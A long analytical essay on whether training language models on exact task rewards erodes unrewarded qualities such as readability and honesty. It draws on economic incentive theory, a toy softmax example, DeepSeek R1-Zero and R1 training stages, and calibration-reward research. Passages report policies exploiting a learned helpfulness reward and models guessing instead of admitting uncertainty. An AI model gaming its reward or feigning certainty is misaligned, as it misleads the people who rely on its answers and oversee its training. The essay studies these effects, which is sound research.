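Training on an exact task reward may not fit the model behind Theorem 1 at all. One step in the proof uses freed resources to increase the reward. But a policy that already solves every training problem gets the maximum pass/fail reward, so cutting its explanations short cannot increase it.

The omitted attribute must also use some resource that correctness needs. Readability may well do so. If a developer caps the length of an answer, a careful explanation takes up room that the policy could have used for a second attempt at the problem. Candour often uses almost no extra room, since "I did not check this numerically" is about as long as the false claim that a check took place. When an attribute uses nothing that correctness needs, C does not rise with the attribute, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the attribute to fall.

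Sometimes a behavior the reward leaves out is incompatible with one that could earn it. In a single attempt, a policy can't both report that it can't solve a problem and submit a guess, and only the guess has any chance of a reward. Allowing a longer response or more computing time doesn't remove this conflict.

The robot in the model also optimises completely, while real training runs stop well short of the limit, often close to the starting model. The theorem therefore describes the direction in which optimisation pushes when its assumptions hold, but how far an actual model moves has to be measured.

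### Paying workers for what can be measured

Economists had studied the same problem in employees decades earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test, and preferred a fixed wage.

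In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus rate α times measured performance. Effort on any task makes further effort on the others harder. They also assume that people like working up to a point, so they will do some work without a bonus.

Their clearest case is a contractor who remodels a home. The completion date is easy to measure. Courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice are not, and the model supposes that the job is worthless to the owner without them. The best α is then zero. With any bonus for speed, the contractor puts all effort into speed. With none, the contractor is content to do a normal amount of work and doesn't mind how to divide it, so the owner can simply ask for a sensible division. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion,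 although delays are common and disruptive, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality. (They grant that homeowners' frequent changes of design would be another explanation.)

A formula from the same article comes even closer to the case of an exact reward. Suppose there are two tasks, only one of them has a measure, and that measure is free of error. If the worker does some of both, the best bonus rate is

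α = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of additional effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the amount by which effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of additional effort on that same task. In this example, B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If the tasks don't interact, C₁₂ is zero and the bonus α should be 1, the full value of the measured work. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the bonus should be 0.5, and if the ratio is 1, the bonus should be zero. If doing one task makes the other easier and the ratio is −0.5, the bonus should be 1.5. Measurement error would reduce these figures further, but when the tasks compete, α should be below 1 even without that error.

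On this theory, strong incentives are safe for someone who also bears the consequences that nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned stores typically get no bonus based on sales or profit. A franchisee loses money if the business runs down. Because a manager doesn't bear that loss, a bonus on this month's sales would tempt the manager to neglect the business.

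The analogy with language models has limits. A policy has no wage or stock of goodwill, although habits from pretraining and earlier tuning may play a similar part, since a strong task reward can displace them and a weak one leaves them intact. The advice to set α to zero doesn't apply well, because a contractor without a bonus still finishes the kitchen, whereas a policy without a task reward doesn't get better at the task. Their more useful recommendation is that an employer should put the easily measured tasks into one job, with strong incentives, and the rest into another. A developer could similarly train one model to find proofs and another to explain them, and never train the second on the exact reward.

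### Remedies that need information but not comparisons

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that several changes to their model prevent the loss. The simplest is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in reward then raises utility by the same amount, provided the included attributes have the same value in the reward as they do to people. They concede that this is hard to do when the set of omitted attributes is large and unknown. A KL penalty is similar but cruder, because it discourages all changes in behaviour, including the ones people want.

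Another remedy is for the human to check the state of the world at regular intervals and keep the reward, replace it or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees very little, because a robot that may do anything to raise its reward could destroy a great deal of diversity for a negligible gain in revenue. The only sure protection is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot lowers an omitted attribute only in order to raise a rewarded one. Then a reward on the J most sensitive attributes is certain to increase utility for at least a short distance from the current state. The human can keep increasing utility by repeatedly updating the reward in this way, as long as the robot moves slowly enough for the human to react.

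In the example, revenue and engagement are the most sensitive attributes at (1, 1, 7, 7), so the designers were right to reward those two. Their mistake was to keep optimizing for them after all four attributes had reached 5.

If the human can both update the reward and have the robot hold the omitted attributes constant, the process converges on the best possible state. In each round, the human rewards the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one. If the state starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), rewarding revenue and diversity moves both to 5, which gives (5, 1, 5, 7) and a utility of 18. Rewarding engagement and well-being in the next round moves those to 5 as well, which gives (5, 5, 5, 5).

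Neth objects that this remedy requires people to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and that people use incomplete rewards because they can't do this. Neth's more modest alternative, "chill optimization", requires people only to tell whether things are getting better or worse overall, and to stop when they get worse. Even that may be difficult if the effects take time to appear or if the changes people see have other causes.

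All these methods need information about what people want beyond the original reward, or at least some way to leave those other things undisturbed, but none of them needs comparisons between answers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list comparisons, demonstrations, corrective feedback and proxy metrics as ways people have taught machines their preferences, and their model treats each as a new reward function that arrives at intervals. A developer who reads a few hundred answers, notices that the explanations have become unreadable and adds a penalty for that has updated the reward in this sense. The theorems therefore support interactive correction without requiring a particular kind of data.

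### Rewarding everything in the wrong proportions

Adding whatever is missing from a reward can also fail to fix it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows this for rewards that rise with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off at different rates than people do. In one example, an AI system runs a restaurant, and its reward increases with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. That reward can still be at its maximum when satisfaction is zero.

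Their theorem applies when the possible states are bounded. It concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can increase unless another decreases. For any utility level η, there is a reward of this kind whose full optimisation brings utility to η or below if and only if some state on the frontier has utility η or below.

In the recommendation example, the frontier includes (10, 0, 0, 0), where everything has gone into revenue and utility is 10. Some reward that increases with all four attributes therefore leads to this point, which is worse than the utility of 14.14 that results from ignoring two of them. A weighted sum with a weight of 100 on revenue and 1 on each of the others comes close, ending at about (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) with a utility of 10.3. So a developer who turns the unstated requirements into scored criteria also has to get the weights roughly right. If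 the task score dominates the total, the other requirements may go largely unmet.

Cross and colleagues say they have proved only that harmful rewards exist. How often training would produce one depends on which rewards are likely, and they make no assumption about that in their model. Some of their constructions are deliberately artificial. In one, a railway junction has four possible switch settings, and a system's values match people's on three of them, but it values the fourth, a train crash, most. Cross and colleagues take the results as a reason to limit optimisation itself, for example with designs that choose from the top fraction of actions instead of always taking the best.

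### Two right answers with no trade-off

Even where the task and the unstated requirements don't compete, training can change how often the policy meets them. Consider a policy that picks one of three answers to a problem. It has an adjustable number θ for each answer and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

πᵢ = e^(θᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(θⱼ)

If answer i has reward rᵢ and the average reward is R̄, the gradient, or the rate at which R̄ increases with θᵢ, is πᵢ · (rᵢ − R̄). Two of the answers are right and differ only in presentation, with one showing habit A and the other habit B.

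| Answer | Probability | Reward | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with habit A | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| Right, with habit B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24 |

The two right answers have the same reward, but the update pushes A three times as strongly because the policy produces it three times as often. A single update with a step size of 1 changes the probabilities to about 0.38, 0.11 and 0.50, which makes A 3.4 times as common as B. If training continues in very small steps until the policy is right 90% of the time, about 89% of the right answers have habit A, up from 75%. At 99% accuracy, about 96% do.

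The probability of habit B starts at 10%, rises to about 12.5% when accuracy is near 70%, falls back to 10% at 90% accuracy, and is down to about 4% at 99%. If B is something people value, such as pointing out the least certain step, this is the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found with learned rewards, even though the reward here has no errors and B does not hurt task performance. If A is the good habit instead, the same training makes it more common with no extra work. The reward is the same for both habits, so their starting frequencies determine which one grows.

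The KL-penalised optimum, by contrast, keeps the ratio between the two right answers at 3, and so does the formula that Cross and colleagues use as their main illustration of an optimiser. Training without a penalty follows the gradient, which makes an early lead grow. A KL penalty would pull the ratio back towards 3 if training continued long enough. GRPO doesn't stop an early lead from growing, because every right answer in a group has the same advantage and the more common kind turns up more often.

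This toy example has three answers that can be adjusted separately. A real network uses the same parameters for many problems, so a habit that is common on one problem may become more or less common because of training on others. Still, the example suggests a narrower version of the claim that optimising the task reduces other qualities: a quality that is left out of the reward and doesn't compete with the task tends to become less common if most of the policy's correct answers lacked it at the start. That gives developers some reason to instil good habits before training on the task reward as well as after it.

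### Games and formal proofs

If the reward already contains everything people want, optimising it can't damage anything they care about. Chess and Go come closest to this. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned these games by playing against itself, with only the result of each game as its reward. Winning within the rules was all that anyone wanted from it, and it could not make an illegal move. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, J equals L, meaning that the reward covers every attribute people care about. If training makes the program stop playing one of two moves that are equally likely to win, nobody is worse off.

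Human comparisons of moves would have added little except the judgement of weaker players. They become more useful when someone wants more than a win. A teacher might prefer a program that plays instructive games or gives a beginner a close match, and the result of the game doesn't measure either.

Formal mathematics resembles these games in some ways. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. In a discussion on Lean Zulip (2025), a chat forum for Lean users, one participant compared training on many automatically translated Lean problems to AlphaZero's approach to Go. Unless the checker has a bug, a proof that passes establishes the formal statement from the stated assumptions.

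Lean cannot determine whether the formal statement is the one people intended. If a translator accidentally adds two contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them and the proof passes. Lean's conventions can also cause mistakes. For natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean. A person has to read the statement to catch such errors, though it is usually far shorter than the proof. A successful check also doesn't show that anyone can follow the argument.

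OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, presented results from an unreleased internal model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Many have Lean proofs, but not all, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. The formal check is valuable because proofs at this level are hard to verify. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers an earlier attempt at ten research-level problems, says the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

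A proof can be valid and still need other work from people. OpenAI promised better citations, exposition and presentation in future releases. The Free Press Journal reported that someone had edited the manuscript on the Riemann zeta function to make it more readable, and that the company planned to fund workshops on understanding the major results. Staff had helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs for a smaller set of results, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, an advisory panel of mathematicians had also urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind each result.

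The room for improvement in the exposition shows only that a proof can be valid without being clear. It doesn't show that a task reward made the writing worse, because the model's writing may have been no clearer before. Someone who wants to rely on a theorem, perhaps to guarantee that software never crashes, can read the formal statement and let Lean check the proof, but a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true still needs an explanation.

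## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1: exact rewards alone, then preference rewards

Testing whether a task reward harms a model's other qualities requires comparing the model before and after training, and developers rarely publish enough for that. The nearest thing to a public experiment is a pair of models that DeepSeek built on the same base and released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on rewards that a program computes. It trained R1 with similar rewards, but also on selected examples and, near the end, with reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes both models and reports scores for each stage of R1's training.

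### R1-Zero: right answers in the right tags

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained to predict text from web pages and e-books. Developers normally fine-tune such a model on example answers before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped that step because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the reference or, for programming problems, whether the code passed its tests. The format reward went to answers that put their reasoning between designated tags. Neither part depended on what the reasoning was like.

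The reasoning problems included 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science, 17,000 from programming contests and 15,000 in logic. The reward was exact partly because the range of tasks was narrow, since Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs, whose correctness is hard to determine. Even on the tasks they kept, a right answer could be weak evidence of good reasoning. The science questions offered four to eight options, so a blind guess earned full marks between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

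Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor's score.

Guo and colleagues avoided neural reward models for this work because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated training.

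DeepSeek used a weak KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps over 10,400 steps of training. The result that correct answers keep their relative frequencies assumes a fixed reference model. Here the reference model changed about 25 times, so a habit that became slightly more common in each period could keep spreading, like habit A in the three-answer example.

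### What fell, and what was never there

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer. The summary after the reasoning gave only the final result. The model was also weak at writing and at open-ended questions. The reward measured none of this. But a model that has only learned to predict text isn't good at explaining things either, so these faults alone don't show that training made the model worse.

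Guo and colleagues report scores for the base model and R1-Zero on eight benchmarks, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model produces output in the format the user asked for, the score fell from 58.6 to 46.6. Only one other score fell, by 0.6. The score on a test of obscure facts rose from 20.1 to 30.3, and the score on a Chinese test of language understanding rose from 82.7 to 93.1.

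So training on the task reward seems to have lowered one unrewarded quality considerably, while most of the others held steady or improved. The size of the IF-Eval drop is uncertain, since a base model's score on such a test depends heavily on the prompt. A program can also check whether a model followed the kind of instruction IF-Eval uses, so a developer could have added this check to the reward without asking anyone to compare answers. None of the eight benchmarks measures whether a person can follow the reasoning.

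### R1, stage by stage

R1's training had four stages. The table gives R1-Zero's scores and then the scores after each of those stages.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Cold start | First reinforcement stage | Second fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
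| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval (format instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended prompts) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended prompts) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

On AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, a version of GPT-4 compares the model's answers with those of another model.

DeepSeek began training R1 on a few thousand "cold-start" examples of reasoning. To make them, Guo and colleagues sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The motive was mainly commercial, because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this style may also lead users to trust the model too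 much. Users can therefore prefer a style that doesn't serve them well, and a reward learned from their choices would favor that style too.

They then fine-tuned the base model on these examples. The resulting model scored 25 points higher than R1-Zero on IF-Eval, about two-thirds of the difference between R1-Zero and the final R1. It also scored about 25 points higher on AlpacaEval and 23 points higher on ArenaHard. The fine-tuning used no reward model and no comparisons between answers, but people had put a good deal of information about what they want into the examples. The model scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples.

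The first reinforcement stage again used rewards computed by programs, and it recovered most of the lost mathematics performance. Its effect on the tests of user preference was small and mixed, as AlpacaEval rose by 5.7 points and ArenaHard fell by 3.8. IF-Eval hardly changed. This is some evidence against the claim that optimising the task lowers other scores. The model had already learned to follow instructions and write readably, and a long run of task training barely changed those scores. The result also fits the suggestion from the softmax example that good habits are more likely to survive task training if they are common before it begins.

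### A rule for staying in one language

Developers did add something to the task reward in that stage. To stop the model from mixing languages, they gave it a further reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belonged to the target language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

To test this reward, Guo and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, with and without it. Language consistency stayed stable with the reward, but without it the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The two runs performed about equally well in mathematics, while the one with the language reward did slightly worse in programming.

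This is better evidence of harm from an incomplete reward than anything in the comparison between R1-Zero and R1, because here only the reward differed. A quality that people value got worse while a program kept scoring the task. The small drop in programming performance suggests some competition between that quality and the task, though far less than in the home remodelling contract. The experiment covers only one quality in one small model, and a simple rule was enough to protect it. People had to notice that they disliked mixed languages, but they didn't have to compare answers to train the model to avoid them.

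The calculation below shows how such a rule affects answers that an exact reward leaves tied. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, language consistency earns up to 1 more, and a mixed answer has a fifth of its words in the wrong language. The middle column assumes a group with equal numbers of all four kinds of answer. The last column assumes every answer is correct and half are mixed.

| Answer | Total reward | Advantage if half are right | Advantage if all are right |
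|---|---|---|---|
| Right, one language | 2.0 | +1.18 | +1.00 |
| Right, mixed | 1.8 | +0.78 | −1.00 |
| Wrong, one language | 1.0 | −0.78 | |
| Wrong, mixed | 0.8 | −1.18 | |

When the policy solves a problem half the time, training still encourages a correct answer in mixed languages, but less strongly than a correct answer in one language. Once the policy always solves the problem, the update depends only on the language reward, and GRPO's scaling makes the gap of 0.2 count as much as a difference between right and wrong would. An extra requirement with a small weight can therefore strongly affect training on easy problems without competing much with correctness on hard ones.

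### New examples, and a fresh start from the base

After the first reinforcement learning stage, Guo and colleagues used the model to produce about 600,000 examples of reasoning. They sampled several answers to each prompt and kept only the correct ones, a method known as rejection sampling. They also threw out chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. For some prompts, no rule could check the answer, so DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model, compared it with a reference answer.

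About 200,000 more examples covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. Many came from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3. DeepSeek used the two sets together to fine-tune the original base model, not the one that had just gone through reinforcement learning.

That restart discarded the parameters shaped by training on task rewards alone, so it is misleading to describe R1 as a repaired R1-Zero. The model instead learned to imitate a selection of correct solutions, after a filter had removed the ones that were most unpleasant to read. This kind of filtering doesn't need a learned reward, but someone still has to decide which features, such as long paragraphs, count as faults.

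### Four hundred steps of preference rewards

The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. Rule-based rewards still covered mathematics, programming and logic. For general prompts, Guo and colleagues used one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3, not a person, chose the preferred answer in each pair. It judged every pair four times with the answers in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear average difference. They also matched the overall lengths of the preferred and rejected answers to limit the usual bias towards long ones. The harmlessness model learned from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, not from comparisons, so only the helpfulness reward counts as preference learning in the narrow sense. The helpfulness reward scored only the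 final summary, whereas the harmlessness reward also covered the reasoning.

DeepSeek used the general prompts and the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps, less than a quarter of the stage. With more steps, the policy began to exploit the helpfulness model. The reward from that model kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell, a familiar result of over-optimising a learned reward. This supports the case for exact rewards, since adding a preference reward can damage performance on a task that a program already scores accurately. DeepSeek dealt with the problem mainly by stopping early.

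During this stage, the model's score rose by 25.5 points on AlpacaEval, 16.7 on ArenaHard and 5.2 on IF-Eval. Its mathematics results improved slightly, and its Codeforces rating rose by 283. So the brief use of preference rewards did not visibly reduce the final model's task performance.

The large gains on ArenaHard and AlpacaEval are less impressive than they look, because R1 may partly have learned what language model judges like. DeepSeek-V3 judged the training pairs with ArenaHard's prompt format, and both benchmarks use another language model as judge. About a week after its release, R1 also shared first place in a style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers. This is some evidence that people like its answers too, but it doesn't show where R1 would have ranked without the last 400 steps.

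### What changed along with the reward

The difference between R1-Zero and R1 can't be attributed to preference learning alone, because too much else changed. R1's training also added the cold-start examples, 800,000 further examples and a rule against mixing languages. Even within the last stage, the general prompts were introduced at the same time as the reward models, after another 1,300 steps on reasoning. On IF-Eval, most of the improvement appeared before any preference reward was used.

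A cleaner test would take two copies of the model after its second fine-tuning and train both on the same prompts, using the helpfulness reward for only one. Readers would then judge the explanations without knowing which copy wrote them. General prompts have no exact reward, so the copy trained without the helpfulness reward would need a neutral substitute, such as further imitation of good examples.

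Giving R1 the qualities people wanted may also have lowered its scores on some benchmarks. R1-Zero scored 9.3 points higher than R1 on CNMO, a Chinese high-school olympiad, and 4.3 points higher on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. R1 did slightly better on AIME and much better in programming. Someone who cares only about the answers to olympiad problems might reasonably have preferred R1-Zero.

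We can conclude even less about preference rewards from the safety results, because they compare R1 with V3, which DeepSeek built on the same base but trained differently afterwards. On DeepSeek's own test set, Guo and colleagues counted 25.2% of R1's responses as unsafe, against 17.6% of V3's. When they combined the questions with jailbreaks, instructions designed to get around a model's safeguards, the figures rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. An external filter that reviewed conversations and withdrew unsafe ones reduced R1's figure with jailbreaks to 4.3%.

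R1 was trained with a harmlessness reward and still did worse than V3, so a brief stage of harmlessness training was not enough to match V3. The extra reasoning training might have made R1 less cautious, or R1 might have seen too few suitable examples. The comparison leaves out R1-Zero, so the figures can't show how much the harmlessness reward helped.

### Where other recipes put preferences

Tülu 3, from 2024, used the opposite order. Lambert and colleagues fine-tuned their model on examples, then on preferences, and only then applied RLVR, which came with slightly lower safety and truthfulness scores. In R1, preference rewards came last, and too many steps with them lowered programming performance. In both cases the final stage could undo some of what an earlier stage had improved, so the order of stages affects which qualities are most at risk.

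Newer recipes still judge open-ended answers, but they rely less on a separate reward model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, had verifiable rewards for mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. On subjective tasks such as creative writing, K2 acted as its own critic and compared pairs of answers using a rubric (a list of criteria), according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a blog post about the model. This is still preference learning in the narrow sense, although the model being trained made the comparisons.

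In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek reports that it no longer uses conventional reward models that output a single number. Rule-based checks and test cases handle tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, a generative reward model evaluates the policy's attempts using rubrics DeepSeek wrote, reasoning in text before giving its assessment. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its other skills.

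DeepSeek's stated reason is partly cost, since training the older kind of reward model takes extensive human annotation and the new method needs only a small, varied set. DeepSeek also says that a judge that can reason gives more robust scores. One worry is that a policy and a judge that share all their parameters will also miss the same errors. If the policy fails to detect a skipped step in an explanation, the judge may miss it too, and both could drift together. The remaining human annotation may limit this problem.

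V4 also changed how the rewards come together. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for domains such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each went through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with rewards suited to its field. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on dividing tasks between jobs. A single student model then learned from more than ten of these teachers by on-policy distillation, which minimises

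Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

where π is the student, πᵢ is a teacher and wᵢ is that teacher's weight. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next piece of text closer to those of the relevant teacher. If the student gives a continuation a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.25, that continuation has a log ratio of about 0.69, which pushes the loss up. *DeepSeek-V4* presents this as a replacement for the earlier stage of mixed reinforcement learning, and as a way to avoid the loss of performance that mixing often caused.

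The method settles conflicts between rewards by assigning prompts to teachers, which can leave unstated requirements such as readability unmet. On a mathematical problem, the student imitates the mathematics specialist. If rewards for correct answers have made that specialist's explanations hard to read, training another teacher to write well won't necessarily help, because the student mostly follows that teacher on other prompts. The mathematics training itself still has to account for readability. DeepSeek did add one requirement beyond correctness to that training, using rule-based length penalties that differ between the model's fast and slow reasoning modes.

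Xiaomi used a similar structure for an earlier model this year. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning for teachers in separate domains, then distillation into one student. In most domains the student matched or beat the best teacher on the benchmarks for mathematics and programming. Those benchmarks check answers, so they don't measure whether the student kept qualities the tasks did not score.

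*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on Xiaomi's newer model, includes an experiment closer to the R1 sequence. The developers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on answers that MiMo had generated for programming, general, visual and cybersecurity tasks. This alone raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, from 32.0 to 44.6. They then applied GRPO to the fine-tuned model in separate domains, with a verifier for each family of tasks. Such fine-tuning can teach a small model a larger one's manner of answering before any task reward and without preference comparisons of its own. The small model would then also inherit the effects of any preference training, or lack of it, that had shaped the answers it copied.

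## Honesty: unanswerable questions and claims that cannot be checked

R1's mathematics results reveal little about its honesty, because both the reward used to train the model and benchmarks such as AIME give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

Suppose a policy has probability q of answering a question correctly, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The expected reward is then q for answering and 0 for abstaining, or declining to answer. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever q is above zero, even if the guess has only a 1% chance of being right.

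In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this argument to explain why models keep hallucinating (producing plausible falsehoods). They prove that if a grader gives only 1 or 0, and always gives 0 for abstaining, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. Of two models with the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will outscore the one that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

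The argument is mainly about benchmarks, which influence training indirectly because developers want good results on them. In RLVR, the same kind of score determines the updates directly.

The falsehoods originate before the reward is applied, though. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained only to predict text will make factual errors even if its training text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect such a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A pass/fail reward later in training does not favor admissions of ignorance over those errors.

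Preference learning has a mixed record on honesty. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which RLHF reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions. They also reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration, meaning how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before RLHF and less so afterwards.

### Putting a price on errors

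A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If an error costs c, an answer earns q − c(1 − q) on average, so answering beats abstaining only if

q > c / (1 + c)

The last column of the table gives the average reward for answering a question that the policy has a 70% chance of getting right.

| Penalty c | Answer only above | Average reward at q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 |
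| 3 | 75% | −0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.00 |

Kalai and colleagues express the same rule by starting from a confidence target t and setting the penalty for an error at t/(1 − t). (One of their examples pairs a target of 75% with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) They want benchmarks to state the target in each question. The real harm of an error varies with the problem, the application and the users, so they accept an explicit target even if it is somewhat arbitrary.

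The penalty for a wrong answer depends on what people want, and the task doesn't specify it. For example, a correct solution to a dosage problem doesn't show how much worse a wrong dose is than no answer. But the penalty is a single number, and a person can set it without comparing two answers.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) builds such a penalty into RLVR. It suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, where a model would then need to be about 99% confident to answer. Stating the penalty in the prompt doesn't seem to be enough for a model that wasn't trained with one. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept giving wrong answers even when the penalty for an error was far larger than the reward for a right answer.

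*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model to follow whatever confidence target the prompt specified. An earlier attempt with the same penalties had failed because the model's error rate barely changed with the target. He and colleagues attribute most of that failure to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. In a group of four wrong answers with reward −c and four abstentions with reward 0, the mean is −c/2 and the standard deviation is c/2. Each wrong answer therefore gets an advantage of −1 and each abstention gets +1, whether c is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty has no effect in any group with only two distinct rewards, and groups with three were rare. So even if a developer chooses a sensible penalty and computes it without error, the training algorithm can cancel out its size.

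Without the division, the wrong answers in that group get −0.5 when c is 1 and −4.5 when c is 9. Such large values can destabilise training, so He and colleagues gradually shrank the rewards for high targets in a way that leaves the threshold for answering unchanged. With a 4-billion-parameter model, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased abstentions from about 19% to 49% of questions, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When the prompt required an answer to every question, the model got 57.4% right, against 58.2% for a model trained with ordinary RLVR, so learning to abstain reduced its accuracy only slightly.

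An accuracy of 81% is still well below a target of 90%. The shortfall was greatest on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, where it averaged 38 percentage points across all targets, compared with 39 for ordinary RLVR. A penalty can teach a policy to act on its uncertainty, but it may do little about confident errors.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of abstaining, a policy can answer and state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward the stated confidence s together with the answer:

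reward = v − (s − v)², where v = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast quality. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Claiming 100% confidence gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.2. Stating 60% gives 0.84 or −0.36, for an average of 0.36. If an answer has probability q of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence s equals q, and it is then q². The policy therefore maximizes its average reward by stating its confidence accurately and choosing the answer most likely to be right, as Damani and colleagues prove.

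Some other standard measures of forecasts would backfire. One is the logarithmic score, which here would add to v the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, so the policy would earn more by giving the wrong answer.

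Good calibration doesn't make a model useful. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a Brier-score reward solved 0.13% of the test problems in a mathematics dataset. Its calibration error was below 0.01 because its confidence in its answers was also close to zero.

Damani and colleagues tested their combined reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about 7 billion parameters. The training questions required facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both from two-thirds of the questions. They then measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

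| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

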